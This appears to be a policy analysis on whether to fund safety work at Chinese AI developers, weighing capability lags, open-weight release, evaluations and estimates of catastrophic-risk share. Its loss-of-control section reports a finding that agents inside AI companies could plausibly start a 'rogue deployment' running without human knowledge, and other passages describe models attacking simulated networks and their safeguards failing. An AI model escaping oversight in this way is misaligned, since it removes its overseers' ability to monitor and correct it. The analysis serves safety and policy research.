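# How much to invest in raising safety practice at Chinese AI developers

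## The decision, the options and who has to choose

A small number of Chinese companies build general-purpose AI models that are not far behind the world's best. Each company has to decide how to test a new model for dangerous abilities, what protections to add, and whether to release it to the public. Those decisions also matter outside China, because a model that helps someone break into a computer network or grow a pathogen can do so in any country. Western philanthropic funders, researchers and governments can try to improve how Chinese companies handle severe risks. They can also put the same money, time and political capital into leading American companies, or into restricting which advanced chips China can buy. None of them has enough to do all of this well, so each has to choose how much to put into each option.

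### The developers

The most capable models currently come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (the *frontier leaders*). The companies keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them.

The *Chinese frontier developers* are a more mixed group. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a strong reasoning model that anyone could download, and the Qwen models of Alibaba, a large cloud-computing company, later found users in many countries (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM series. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable downloadable model in existence when it came out in June 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). ByteDance,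 the company behind TikTok, publishes some of its models and keeps others to itself. The *capability lag*, the delay between the leading American models and the leading open Chinese ones, is roughly six months by the usual Silicon Valley estimate, which Webster cites.

A model is downloadable if its developer has published its weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately and alter it. Such models, including GLM-5.2, are called *open-weight* models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes that users can keep their data in-house and adapt these models to their own tasks, and that safety researchers can study their internals. It also notes that the developer permanently loses the power to monitor for misuse,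 ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, because nobody can recall the copies.

Chinese companies have no fixed policy on releasing model weights. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites Moonshot staff as saying that the research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed model. An outsider who hopes to influence a release decision is joining a debate that staff are already having.

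### What safety practice consists of

A developer's *safety practice* is whatever it does to find and reduce severe risks: testing, safeguards, release decisions, security, incident reporting and safety research. Moonshot provided an example in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. A company cannot supervise people who run its model on their own machines, so Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the filtering. The filtering lowered the score by about a tenth, and the model still did better than its predecessor.

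A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could escape human control or give serious help with, say, biological weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes ran one on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. They had it attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every model's score overstates how well it would do against a defended network. The institutes separately found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting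 offensive work. A weak model with no safeguards can pose a similar risk to a strong model with good ones, but the two need different remedies.

Evaluations are useful when someone acts on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A *frontier safety framework* is a published document that commits a developer to such responses in advance by stating which capabilities trigger which precautions. According to the report, 12 companies issued or updated one in 2025. In China, a prominent example is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with an analysis that applied it to the risks of Chinese and foreign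 models.

### Chinese safety bodies

Those two organisations recur, and so do three others.

Concordia AI studies AI safety in China and explains it to foreigners. It publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and a yearly report on the state of the field, and runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models. Shanghai AI Laboratory does technical research and tests models for severe risks.

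The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, but its Chinese name translates as "network", and that is the better description. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and does no model testing of its own. Its members do test, Shanghai AI Laboratory among them. In October 2025 it had neither dedicated staff nor a budget, the same three researchers reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025)

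The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank with ties to the state, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI. TC260 is a national standards committee and one of the most important bodies setting AI standards in China.

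Some people hold positions in several of these institutions. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, belongs to CnAISDA's leadership and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Wei Kai of CAICT, who is also involved in CnAISDA, is a vice-chair of that working group. An outsider may therefore reach several institutions by persuading a few people, but support from four institutions may mean the support of only two or three people.

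### The options

Some options aim at Chinese practice directly. A *track-two dialogue* is an unofficial meeting of experts from two countries, in which nobody can commit a government. *Track one* is official, and *track 1.5* mixes officials and experts. Unofficial meetings can continue when governments stop talking, as the American and Chinese governments did on AI safety for two years. *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), another issue of Concordia's newsletter, reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue. By November the plan was to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

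*Shared evaluation* means testing that parties in different countries run together, run in parallel by an agreed method, or accept from one another. In the Kimi K3 test, for example, two allies jointly tested a Chinese model. Including a Chinese tester would be a larger step, and there is some Chinese interest in it. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that, at the first meeting of TC260's working group in March 2026, Zhou Bowen called for exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results.

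*Technical exchange* means sharing methods for making models safer, through papers, code, visits or briefings. It can happen without any meeting. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its risk evaluations with Inspect, software that Britain's institute wrote.

The alternatives don't try to change safety practice at Chinese developers. A funder or government can focus on the frontier leaders by paying for outside tests of their models, supporting research into controlling very capable systems, or pressing for laws that bind them. A government can also impose *compute controls*, which limit access to advanced AI chips, the equipment that makes them, or rented computing power. These controls affect what Chinese developers can build, whatever their safety practice is like.

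The options affect one another. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe a shortage of leading chips in China that affects safety evaluation as well as training. An export control that slows a developer may therefore also leave its safety testers with less computing power, though how much less depends on how the company rations its chips. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls will change its calculation. If that is right, controls make dialogue more productive, but they could instead make it impossible by driving Chinese officials from the table. The events of November 2026 are consistent with either outcome so far. CNA's *Warm embrace,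 fragile truce* (2026) reported new American curbs on AI chips around the time of the leaders' summit in Shenzhen, where the two presidents still agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

### Three kinds of decider

A philanthropic funder can easily divide its money between projects and can move it fairly easily, for example from a dialogue one year to a testing group the next. It cannot convene official talks or restrict chips, but it can pay for research that governments use when they do. Its main difficulty is often finding people able to use the money, since a grant for shared evaluations achieves little if no one trusted by both sides is available to run them.

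A researcher commits working years and reputation, and both are hard to divide among projects. Learning Chinese and building contacts in Beijing takes years and is useful mostly in one line of work, so a researcher cannot diversify as a foundation can, and personal fit matters much more. A collaboration that was respectable when it began can also look bad on a CV two years later, a risk that funders tend to leave out of their calculations. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with or transferring technology to those listed. Non-commercial contact remained legal, but the boundaries are unclear on a subject as technical as AI, and Elmgren and colleagues expect the listing to scare researchers off.

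A government invests officials' time and bargaining power. Only governments can hold track-one talks or impose compute controls, and they have to weigh AI against everything else they want from China. A tariff deal was still unfinished when the leaders met in Shenzhen, and if Washington wins a concession on model testing, it may have to give up one on trade. Britain has a testing institute that other countries respect but much less leverage over chips than the United States, so the two governments' best next steps would probably differ even if they agreed about every fact.

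### What the next unit of effort changes

People who argue about this subject often begin by asking how important China is. The question sounds sensible and does not help much with the choice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four tenths of the catastrophic risk from AI runs through Chinese developers and six tenths through American ones. It is tempting to split a budget in the same proportions. But suppose also that the next million dollars in China would pay for one more meeting among people who already agree, while the same million in the United States would pay for a test that nobody else would run. Then the whole million should go to the test. Swap those two facts and the whole million should go to China, with the shares of risk exactly as before. (A funder with a hundred million is in a different position. It uses up the best openings as it goes and will have to spread its money.)

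Bad safety practice at a Chinese company does not by itself show that effort should go there. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, one each from China, the United States and Europe.

The effect of additional effort depends on what is in short supply, which can be hard to see from outside. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government. A grant for faster testing would not have helped, because the government had yet to decide to publish the results.

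To work out what a unit of effort would change, a decider has to answer four questions.

1. How much of the total catastrophic risk from AI depends on what Chinese developers do? This is their *risk share*. The answer turns largely on a disagreement about where danger starts. On the *leader-first view*, catastrophe will most likely come from the most capable models in the world, so the leaders' conduct matters most. Chinese experts have told Webster something close to this: if AI systems produce extraordinary new dangers, the Americans should meet them first. On the *threshold view*, danger begins at an absolute level of capability, which followers also reach, so their conduct matters too.

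2. How much of that risk would better practice remove? Moonshot's filtering lowered a hacking score by a tenth. Some risks may barely respond to anything a single developer does, for instance if a rival publishes an equally capable model without the filter.

3. How far does outside effort change practice, beyond what would have happened anyway? This is the *adoption gain*, and it is easy to overstate. Moonshot announced its filtering three months after the British and American institutes had published their finding about Kimi K3's safeguards, and about a week after Beijing had proposed export controls on AI tools for making malware. Anyone who had worked on either could be tempted to take credit. The proposal can hardly have been the trigger, because a company filters training data before it trains the model. The institutes' test might have been, or Moonshot might have done the same without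 it.

4. What harm could the effort do? Advice on making a model safer can also make it more capable, and a joint test can lend a developer a reputation for care that it has not earned. Officials who trade away a chip control for a promise about testing may find that the promise lapses first. Harms of this kind can outweigh a small gain, so a decider has to estimate them even when the first three answers look encouraging.

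## How much catastrophic risk runs through Chinese developers

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there are no past cases from which to estimate Chinese developers' share of the risk. Estimating it requires breaking the question into smaller ones that are easier to argue about.

One way to do this is to treat the total risk of an AI catastrophe as 100 points. Divide the points between misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to do enormous harm, and loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. Then ask how many points would disappear if every Chinese developer took all the precautions of a very careful company while everyone else carried on as now. That number is the risk share. It has four parts:

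- misuse of weights that Chinese developers have published;
- loss of control of a Chinese model, either in use or inside the company that built it;
- the chance that a Chinese developer takes the lead, so that the dangers of the frontier arise there;
- the extra risk that the frontier leaders run when fear of careless Chinese rivals makes them hurry.

Shares calculated this way can add up to more than 100%. For example, an American company might skip a test because a Chinese rival is close behind. If a disaster follows, more care at either company might have prevented it, so the same risk counts toward both companies' shares. The method also leaves out harms that safety practice would not affect, such as those from a government's decision to use AI in a war.

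### How far behind Chinese models are

All four parts depend on the capability lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability C should score about 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. By this measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

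Epoch AI compared open-weight models from all countries with closed ones in 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best downloadable model and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test was generous to open models because Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled scores and treated the open model as level if it won at least 5 per cent of the time. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher central estimate. The average gap was 8 points, which is equivalent to about seven months of progress, since Epoch says the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year.

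Other estimates use different tests or newer models. In spring 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate for the same model. Just after Kimi K3's release in July, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated its lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, using both Epoch's index and one from Artificial Analysis. The most recent figure is from late November, when Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

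| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Council on Foreign Relations | DeepSeek V4, the company's own estimate | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, government tests | about 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
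| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Ahmed | Chinese models, November 2026 | up to 9 |

Much of the spread in estimates of the lag comes from who chose the tests. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, and two of the benchmarks used questions that DeepSeek could not have trained on. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics, but that in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development it did worse than DeepSeek had suggested. Epoch also sees evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Estimates based on public benchmarks therefore probably understate the lag.

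The weighting also matters, because tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is very good at those. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline largely on similar results, including a front-end coding test in which Kimi K3 beat the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent, but a small percentage difference in scores can represent months of progress. The 8-point gap on Epoch's index was only about 5 per cent of the leading model's score that spring, yet it represented about seven months of progress.

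The gap is wider on long tasks. In June GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a demanding coding benchmark, against 75.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but on the harder SWE-Marathon it scored 13 against 26, according to *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？”* (鲍, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Yet when Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none, including the top two on Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A catastrophic attack would be long and messy work, so benchmark scores probably overstate how close any model is to carrying one out.

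Developers can hold back closed models, and comparisons of published models miss that delay. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch. Chinese developers could start holding models back too. In Epoch's spring data, the best Chinese open model, Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, so the lag was about the same for open and closed models. If Chinese companies keep their best models closed, downloadable models will lag further behind than Chinese developers do.

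All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. Someone preparing defences needs to know how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level, which can be much longer. scaling01's trend lines put Chinese models about six months behind on the first measure, but about 11 months from matching Mythos Preview's April level (a little under nine for Moonshot and Z.ai alone). Four to nine months is a reasonable working range for the lag, with the upper end more likely for hard tasks and for abilities that developers do not advertise.

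### Misuse of published weights

For a Chinese open-weight model to contribute to a catastrophe, several conditions must hold. The model must have a dangerous ability, and its developer must publish it anyway. Someone must get past whatever safeguards it has, which is not hard for anyone who can alter the weights. That person must also have whatever else the attack requires, such as a laboratory or a way into a network, and the defences have to fail. Finally, the attack must be one that no other available model would have made possible.

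If Chinese developers stopped releasing models tomorrow, attackers would keep the ones they already have and could turn to American or European ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model from August 2025, scores about 141 on Epoch's index, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scores about 152. At 14 points a year, that gap is roughly nine months of progress, though newer Western releases may have narrowed it. So restraint by every Chinese developer might have delayed attackers by about that long, which is useful but temporary.

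Restraint by one Chinese developer would do much less, because so many others could publish instead. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyber operations, according to AI companies' security analyses cited by Bengio and colleagues. This is far short of catastrophe, and closed American models can be misused too. But when misuse depends on open weights, it will often depend on Chinese ones, because the best open weights have lately been Chinese.

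### Loss of control of a Chinese model

To escape its operators' control, a model would need the ability to act alone for a long time, some tendency to pursue aims the operators do not share, and a gap in the monitoring. The best evidence on this risk comes from the United States. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A minimal rogue deployment would be an early step towards a catastrophe rather than a catastrophe itself.

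The study covered no Chinese company. If the American agents had this ability by June 2026, a lag of four to nine months means Chinese agents would have it by some point between October 2026 and March 2027. The danger depends on how widely Chinese companies use agents in their own research and how closely they monitor them, and outsiders know little about either.

Once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer control the copies. But each copy has only the computing power its user gives it, while agents inside a large developer have a great deal within reach, so the greater danger is probably inside the company, before release.

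### A Chinese developer in the lead

If a Chinese company built the world's most capable model, every argument for concentrating on the frontier leaders would apply to that company. Some people expect the gap to close soon. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it would happen sooner (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*).

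A developer that matches last June's model is still behind, though, because newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped Epoch's index by November. scaling01 calculates that the Chinese and American trends on that index never cross. Anthropic was gaining 18 to 25 points a year, depending on whether Mythos Preview counts, while Z.ai was gaining about 16 and Moonshot 14. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese trend passes the American one in late 2027. That index rewards the skills in which Chinese models are strongest, so the Epoch forecast deserves more weight. A 3 to 10 per cent chance that a Chinese developer leads when the worst dangers arrive seems fair, but this is a judgement, and a breakthrough in training methods could change it.

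### Hurry among the frontier leaders

Fear of a rival can make a company less careful. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold, and that some of them made their conduct depend on what competitors do. Governments face similar pressure. The Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China racing to build more powerful models even as both voice concern about them.

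Only a small part of this belongs in the Chinese risk share. American companies may well worry most about each other, and a Chinese rival frightens people mainly because its models are good. A rival four months behind would be just as frightening if it tested its models thoroughly and stayed four months behind. Better Chinese practice reduces the hurry if leaders were using Chinese carelessness as a reason (or an excuse) for their own, and if they believe that the improvement is real. It may also help because a Chinese developer that tested as thoroughly as American companies would release its models later. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for about a month of hidden lead.

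### Where danger begins

The leader-first view and the threshold view weigh these four parts very differently. The leader-first argument runs like this:

1. The most dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable models.
2. Once they appear, companies and governments build defences before other developers catch up.
3. Chinese developers will go on being followers.
4. So most of the risk depends on how the leaders behave.

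And the threshold argument like this:

1. Some abilities are dangerous at a fixed level, even if better models exist elsewhere.
2. Chinese developers reach that level some months after the leaders.
3. Some of them then publish the weights, which nobody can recall.
4. Defences take longer to build than the followers take to catch up.
5. So a substantial part of the risk depends on how the followers behave.

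The two sides can agree about most of this, but they disagree about timing. Suppose defences against some ability take D months to build after the leaders first show it, and the ability appears in a downloadable model after L months. The world is exposed for D − L months, or not at all if D is smaller than L.

If browser makers need at most three months to fix the flaws that a new model finds, a lag of four months is enough, and the leader-first view is right about those flaws. But a hospital with old equipment, or a country that wants to screen every order for synthetic DNA, might need two years to put its defences in place. With D at 24 months, a lag of four months leaves 20 months of exposure and a lag of nine months leaves 15, so more than doubling the lag removes only a quarter of the exposure. For slow defences like these, the threshold view is right, and the argument about whether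 China is four or nine months behind hardly matters.

The British and American tests of Kimi K3 show one ability spreading from closed models to open ones. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, six steps short of Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI had already seen four closed models complete the whole attack, two of them in more than half of their attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once, a few days before its weights were due to be released, so the ability was about to become available to anyone, though in a much less reliable form.

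Kimi K3 lacked the most serious skill in the same tests. A second benchmark asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading models gained the ability to run any code they liked, which amounts to taking over the target, in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 never did. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if somebody gave it a way in. On the leader-first view, that is a nuisance that defenders had been warned about, while on the threshold view it is the first of several dangerous capabilities to spread, and another downloadable model will eventually have the skill that Kimi K3 lacked in July.

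The threshold view has more support in biology. In 2025, leading models were already capable enough to prompt extra safeguards against biological misuse. If Chinese models lag in biology about as much as they do in general, they reached that level by about September 2026 at the latest. Defences against a new pathogen are slow to put in place, and the safeguards on a downloadable model are easy to remove. The leader-first view fits loss of control better, because AI agents in a trailing company would have to outwit defenders equipped with stronger models. Decision-makers can therefore apply each view to the dangers it fits.

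### Measuring Chinese models in absolute terms

If danger begins at a fixed level of capability, risk depends on what each model can do and how well its safeguards hold, regardless of which developer is ahead. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform measures both for models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, a model gets a capability score from benchmarks of dangerous knowledge or skill, and a safety score from benchmarks of how often it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it, or answers honestly. The two scores are combined into a risk index, on which capable models with weak safeguards score worst.

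The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, provides a baseline. Over the previous year, the highest risk index of any model rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. DeepSeek and Qwen rose and then fell in the three misuse domains, while Tencent's Hunyuan climbed steeply in biology. Grok, an American model, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk. Safeguards were poor across the industry. On one set of harmful biological questions, 35 per cent of models refused fewer than half.

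Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. This suggests that "Chinese safety practice" is not a single quantity. Work on refusals may reduce the misuse part of the risk share without changing the other parts.

Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July, and its August update reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from the change of version, as new tests can move a score without any change in the models. Even allowing generously for that, the upward trend matches the cyber tests. In July 2025, when researchers first applied China's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to leading models, none had crossed a "red line", the level at which development or deployment should stop.

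*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a June report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is harsher on Chinese models in particular. It examined systems from seven developers (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu) and found that they could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Remler also argues for the threshold view on practical grounds, because he thinks policy based on rankings breeds complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

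Remler's subject is national security, which only partly overlaps with catastrophic risk. Much of his case concerns censorship, surveillance, espionage and economic dependence. Those may be serious, but better testing for biological or cyber risks would not change them, and by his account many of them are what the Chinese state wants from the technology. Only the parts on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the spread of poorly protected models bear on the risk share. Remler also points out that Western researchers have studied American systems far more closely than Chinese ones, so for any estimate of the risk share, a thin record of danger in China is weak evidence of safety.

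### A range for the risk share

The table gives numbers for the four parts. The leader-first view assigns 80 of the 100 points to loss of control, the danger most closely tied to the most capable systems. The threshold view divides the 100 points equally. Each range is a judgement, and a reader who disagrees can change it and add up the column again.

| Part | Leader-first view (misuse 20, loss of control 80) | Threshold view (misuse 50, loss of control 50) |
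|---|---|---|
| Misuse of published weights | 10–30% of 20 = 2 to 6 | 30–60% of 50 = 15 to 30 |
| Loss of control of a trailing Chinese model | 2–5% of 80 = 1.6 to 4 | 15–40% of 50 = 7.5 to 20 |
| Chinese developer in the lead | 3–10% of 80 = 2.4 to 8 | 1–4% of 50 = 0.5 to 2 |
| Hurry among the leaders | 2–10% of 80 = 1.6 to 8 | 2–10% of 50 = 1 to 5 |
| Chinese risk share | about 8 to 26 | 24 to 57 |

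The misuse row goes no higher than 60 per cent on the threshold view because attackers can also misuse closed models and older Western weights. The lead matters less on that view, since a developer that arrives first adds only the danger of arriving some months early. The totals assume that the inputs are all low or all high, so the true range is probably a little narrower. Weighting the two views equally and taking the middle of each range gives about 29 per cent.

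These figures are rough estimates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, concludes that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic AI risks are still not well understood. Still, a share below 5 per cent would require Chinese weights, agents and competition all to add almost no risk. A share above 60 per cent would be hard to explain when American companies still have the most capable models.

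Several observations would narrow the range, and some could come soon:

- The date on which a downloadable model first takes over its target in the browser test. If that happens within a few months of July 2026, while many systems remain unpatched, the threshold column becomes the better guide for cyberattacks. If it takes a year, or the attacks no longer work by then, the leader-first column does.
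- Incident reports that name the model an attacker used. If serious attackers mostly use stolen or resold access to closed American models, the misuse row is too high.
- A study like METR's inside one large Chinese developer. The loss-of-control row of the threshold column runs from 7.5 to 20 points mainly because nobody outside has looked.
- A Chinese model at the top of Epoch's index, or within two months of it on tests that its developer had not seen. Either would call for a much higher chance of a Chinese lead.
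- The reasons that frontier leaders give when they shorten a test or drop a promise. If they cite one another and never China, most of the points for hurry should go.

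## What Chinese developers do now and what has changed their practice

In June 2026 there was little public evidence of the best-known Chinese developers' work on severe risks. By the end of November, one had delayed a release because its model was good at hacking, two had limited the cyber-related data in their training material, and others had set up a safety team or paid outsiders to test a model. A funder needs to know why, because money spent encouraging these practices doesn't increase adoption if the companies were going to adopt them anyway.

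### The record up to June 2026

The fullest comparison of Chinese and Western companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, used published documents and a questionnaire to gather evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven experts, one of whom heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded each company in six areas against an absolute standard. Each expert chose their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall results and those for four of the six areas.

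| Company | Based in | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
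| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

No company did well, and the three that failed are in the United States, China and Europe. The Chinese companies' weakness is fairly specific. Z.ai and Alibaba got better grades than Meta for current harms, which includes standard safety benchmarks, watermarking and privacy, but they failed on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and testing by outsiders. None of the three Chinese companies had published a frontier safety framework. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation and gives them little credit for leadership, which suggests that they do little more than the state asks.

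The grades partly measure openness, since a company that tests in secret looks the same as one that does not test. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return the questionnaire. The institute did not grade Moonshot, ByteDance or Tencent, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before any of the changes described below. Z.ai and DeepSeek had both fallen below the D they received the previous winter, so the later changes did not continue a steady improvement (though OpenAI's grade fell too, and the reviewers may have become stricter).

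Safety reporting also starts from a low base. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column, describes Chinese companies' past practice using an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Developers published a safety report with 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. Concordia AI reportedly counted companies instead of releases, and found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results with at least one release in the past year. Both figures can be right, because a company that reports on its flagship and then releases a dozen small variants without reports still counts towards Concordia's five but lowers the share of releases with reports. The count by company is more useful for assessing catastrophic risk, because the flagship is usually the most dangerous model, but it sets a low bar because a company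 needs to publish results for only one model.

### The changes from August to November

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it did this because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. It then released the weights in stages. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's guardrails were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks. Two weeks may be long enough for a software maker to patch a flaw it already knows about, but if a defence takes 24 months to build, two weeks is only about 2 per cent of the time needed.

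At least four explanations for the delay fit the dates. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a limited launch in April, so Z.ai had a recent example to copy. British and American testers had found fault with Kimi K3's safeguards in July. Also in July, according to press reports that Graylin and colleagues cite, Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, which gave companies that publish weights a reason to show they could do so carefully. Finally, the test results may have alarmed Z.ai's own staff. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be. The dates count against a fifth explanation, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, because the standards committee TC260 didn't issue it until September, though Z.ai may have known what was coming.

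Within weeks of Moonshot's announcement that it had filtered cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent announced a similar measure. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity training data for Hy4, which it launched on 4 November, to reduce misuse. Tencent probably did not copy Moonshot, because the announcements were so close together that it would have had to apply the limits late in training. Something earlier probably influenced both companies. The possible influences are much the same as for Z.ai, but there is one more. Both companies publish weights, and users can remove a trained refusal more easily than they can restore knowledge that a model never acquired. Engineers at the two companies could have arrived at the same solution to that problem without outside help.

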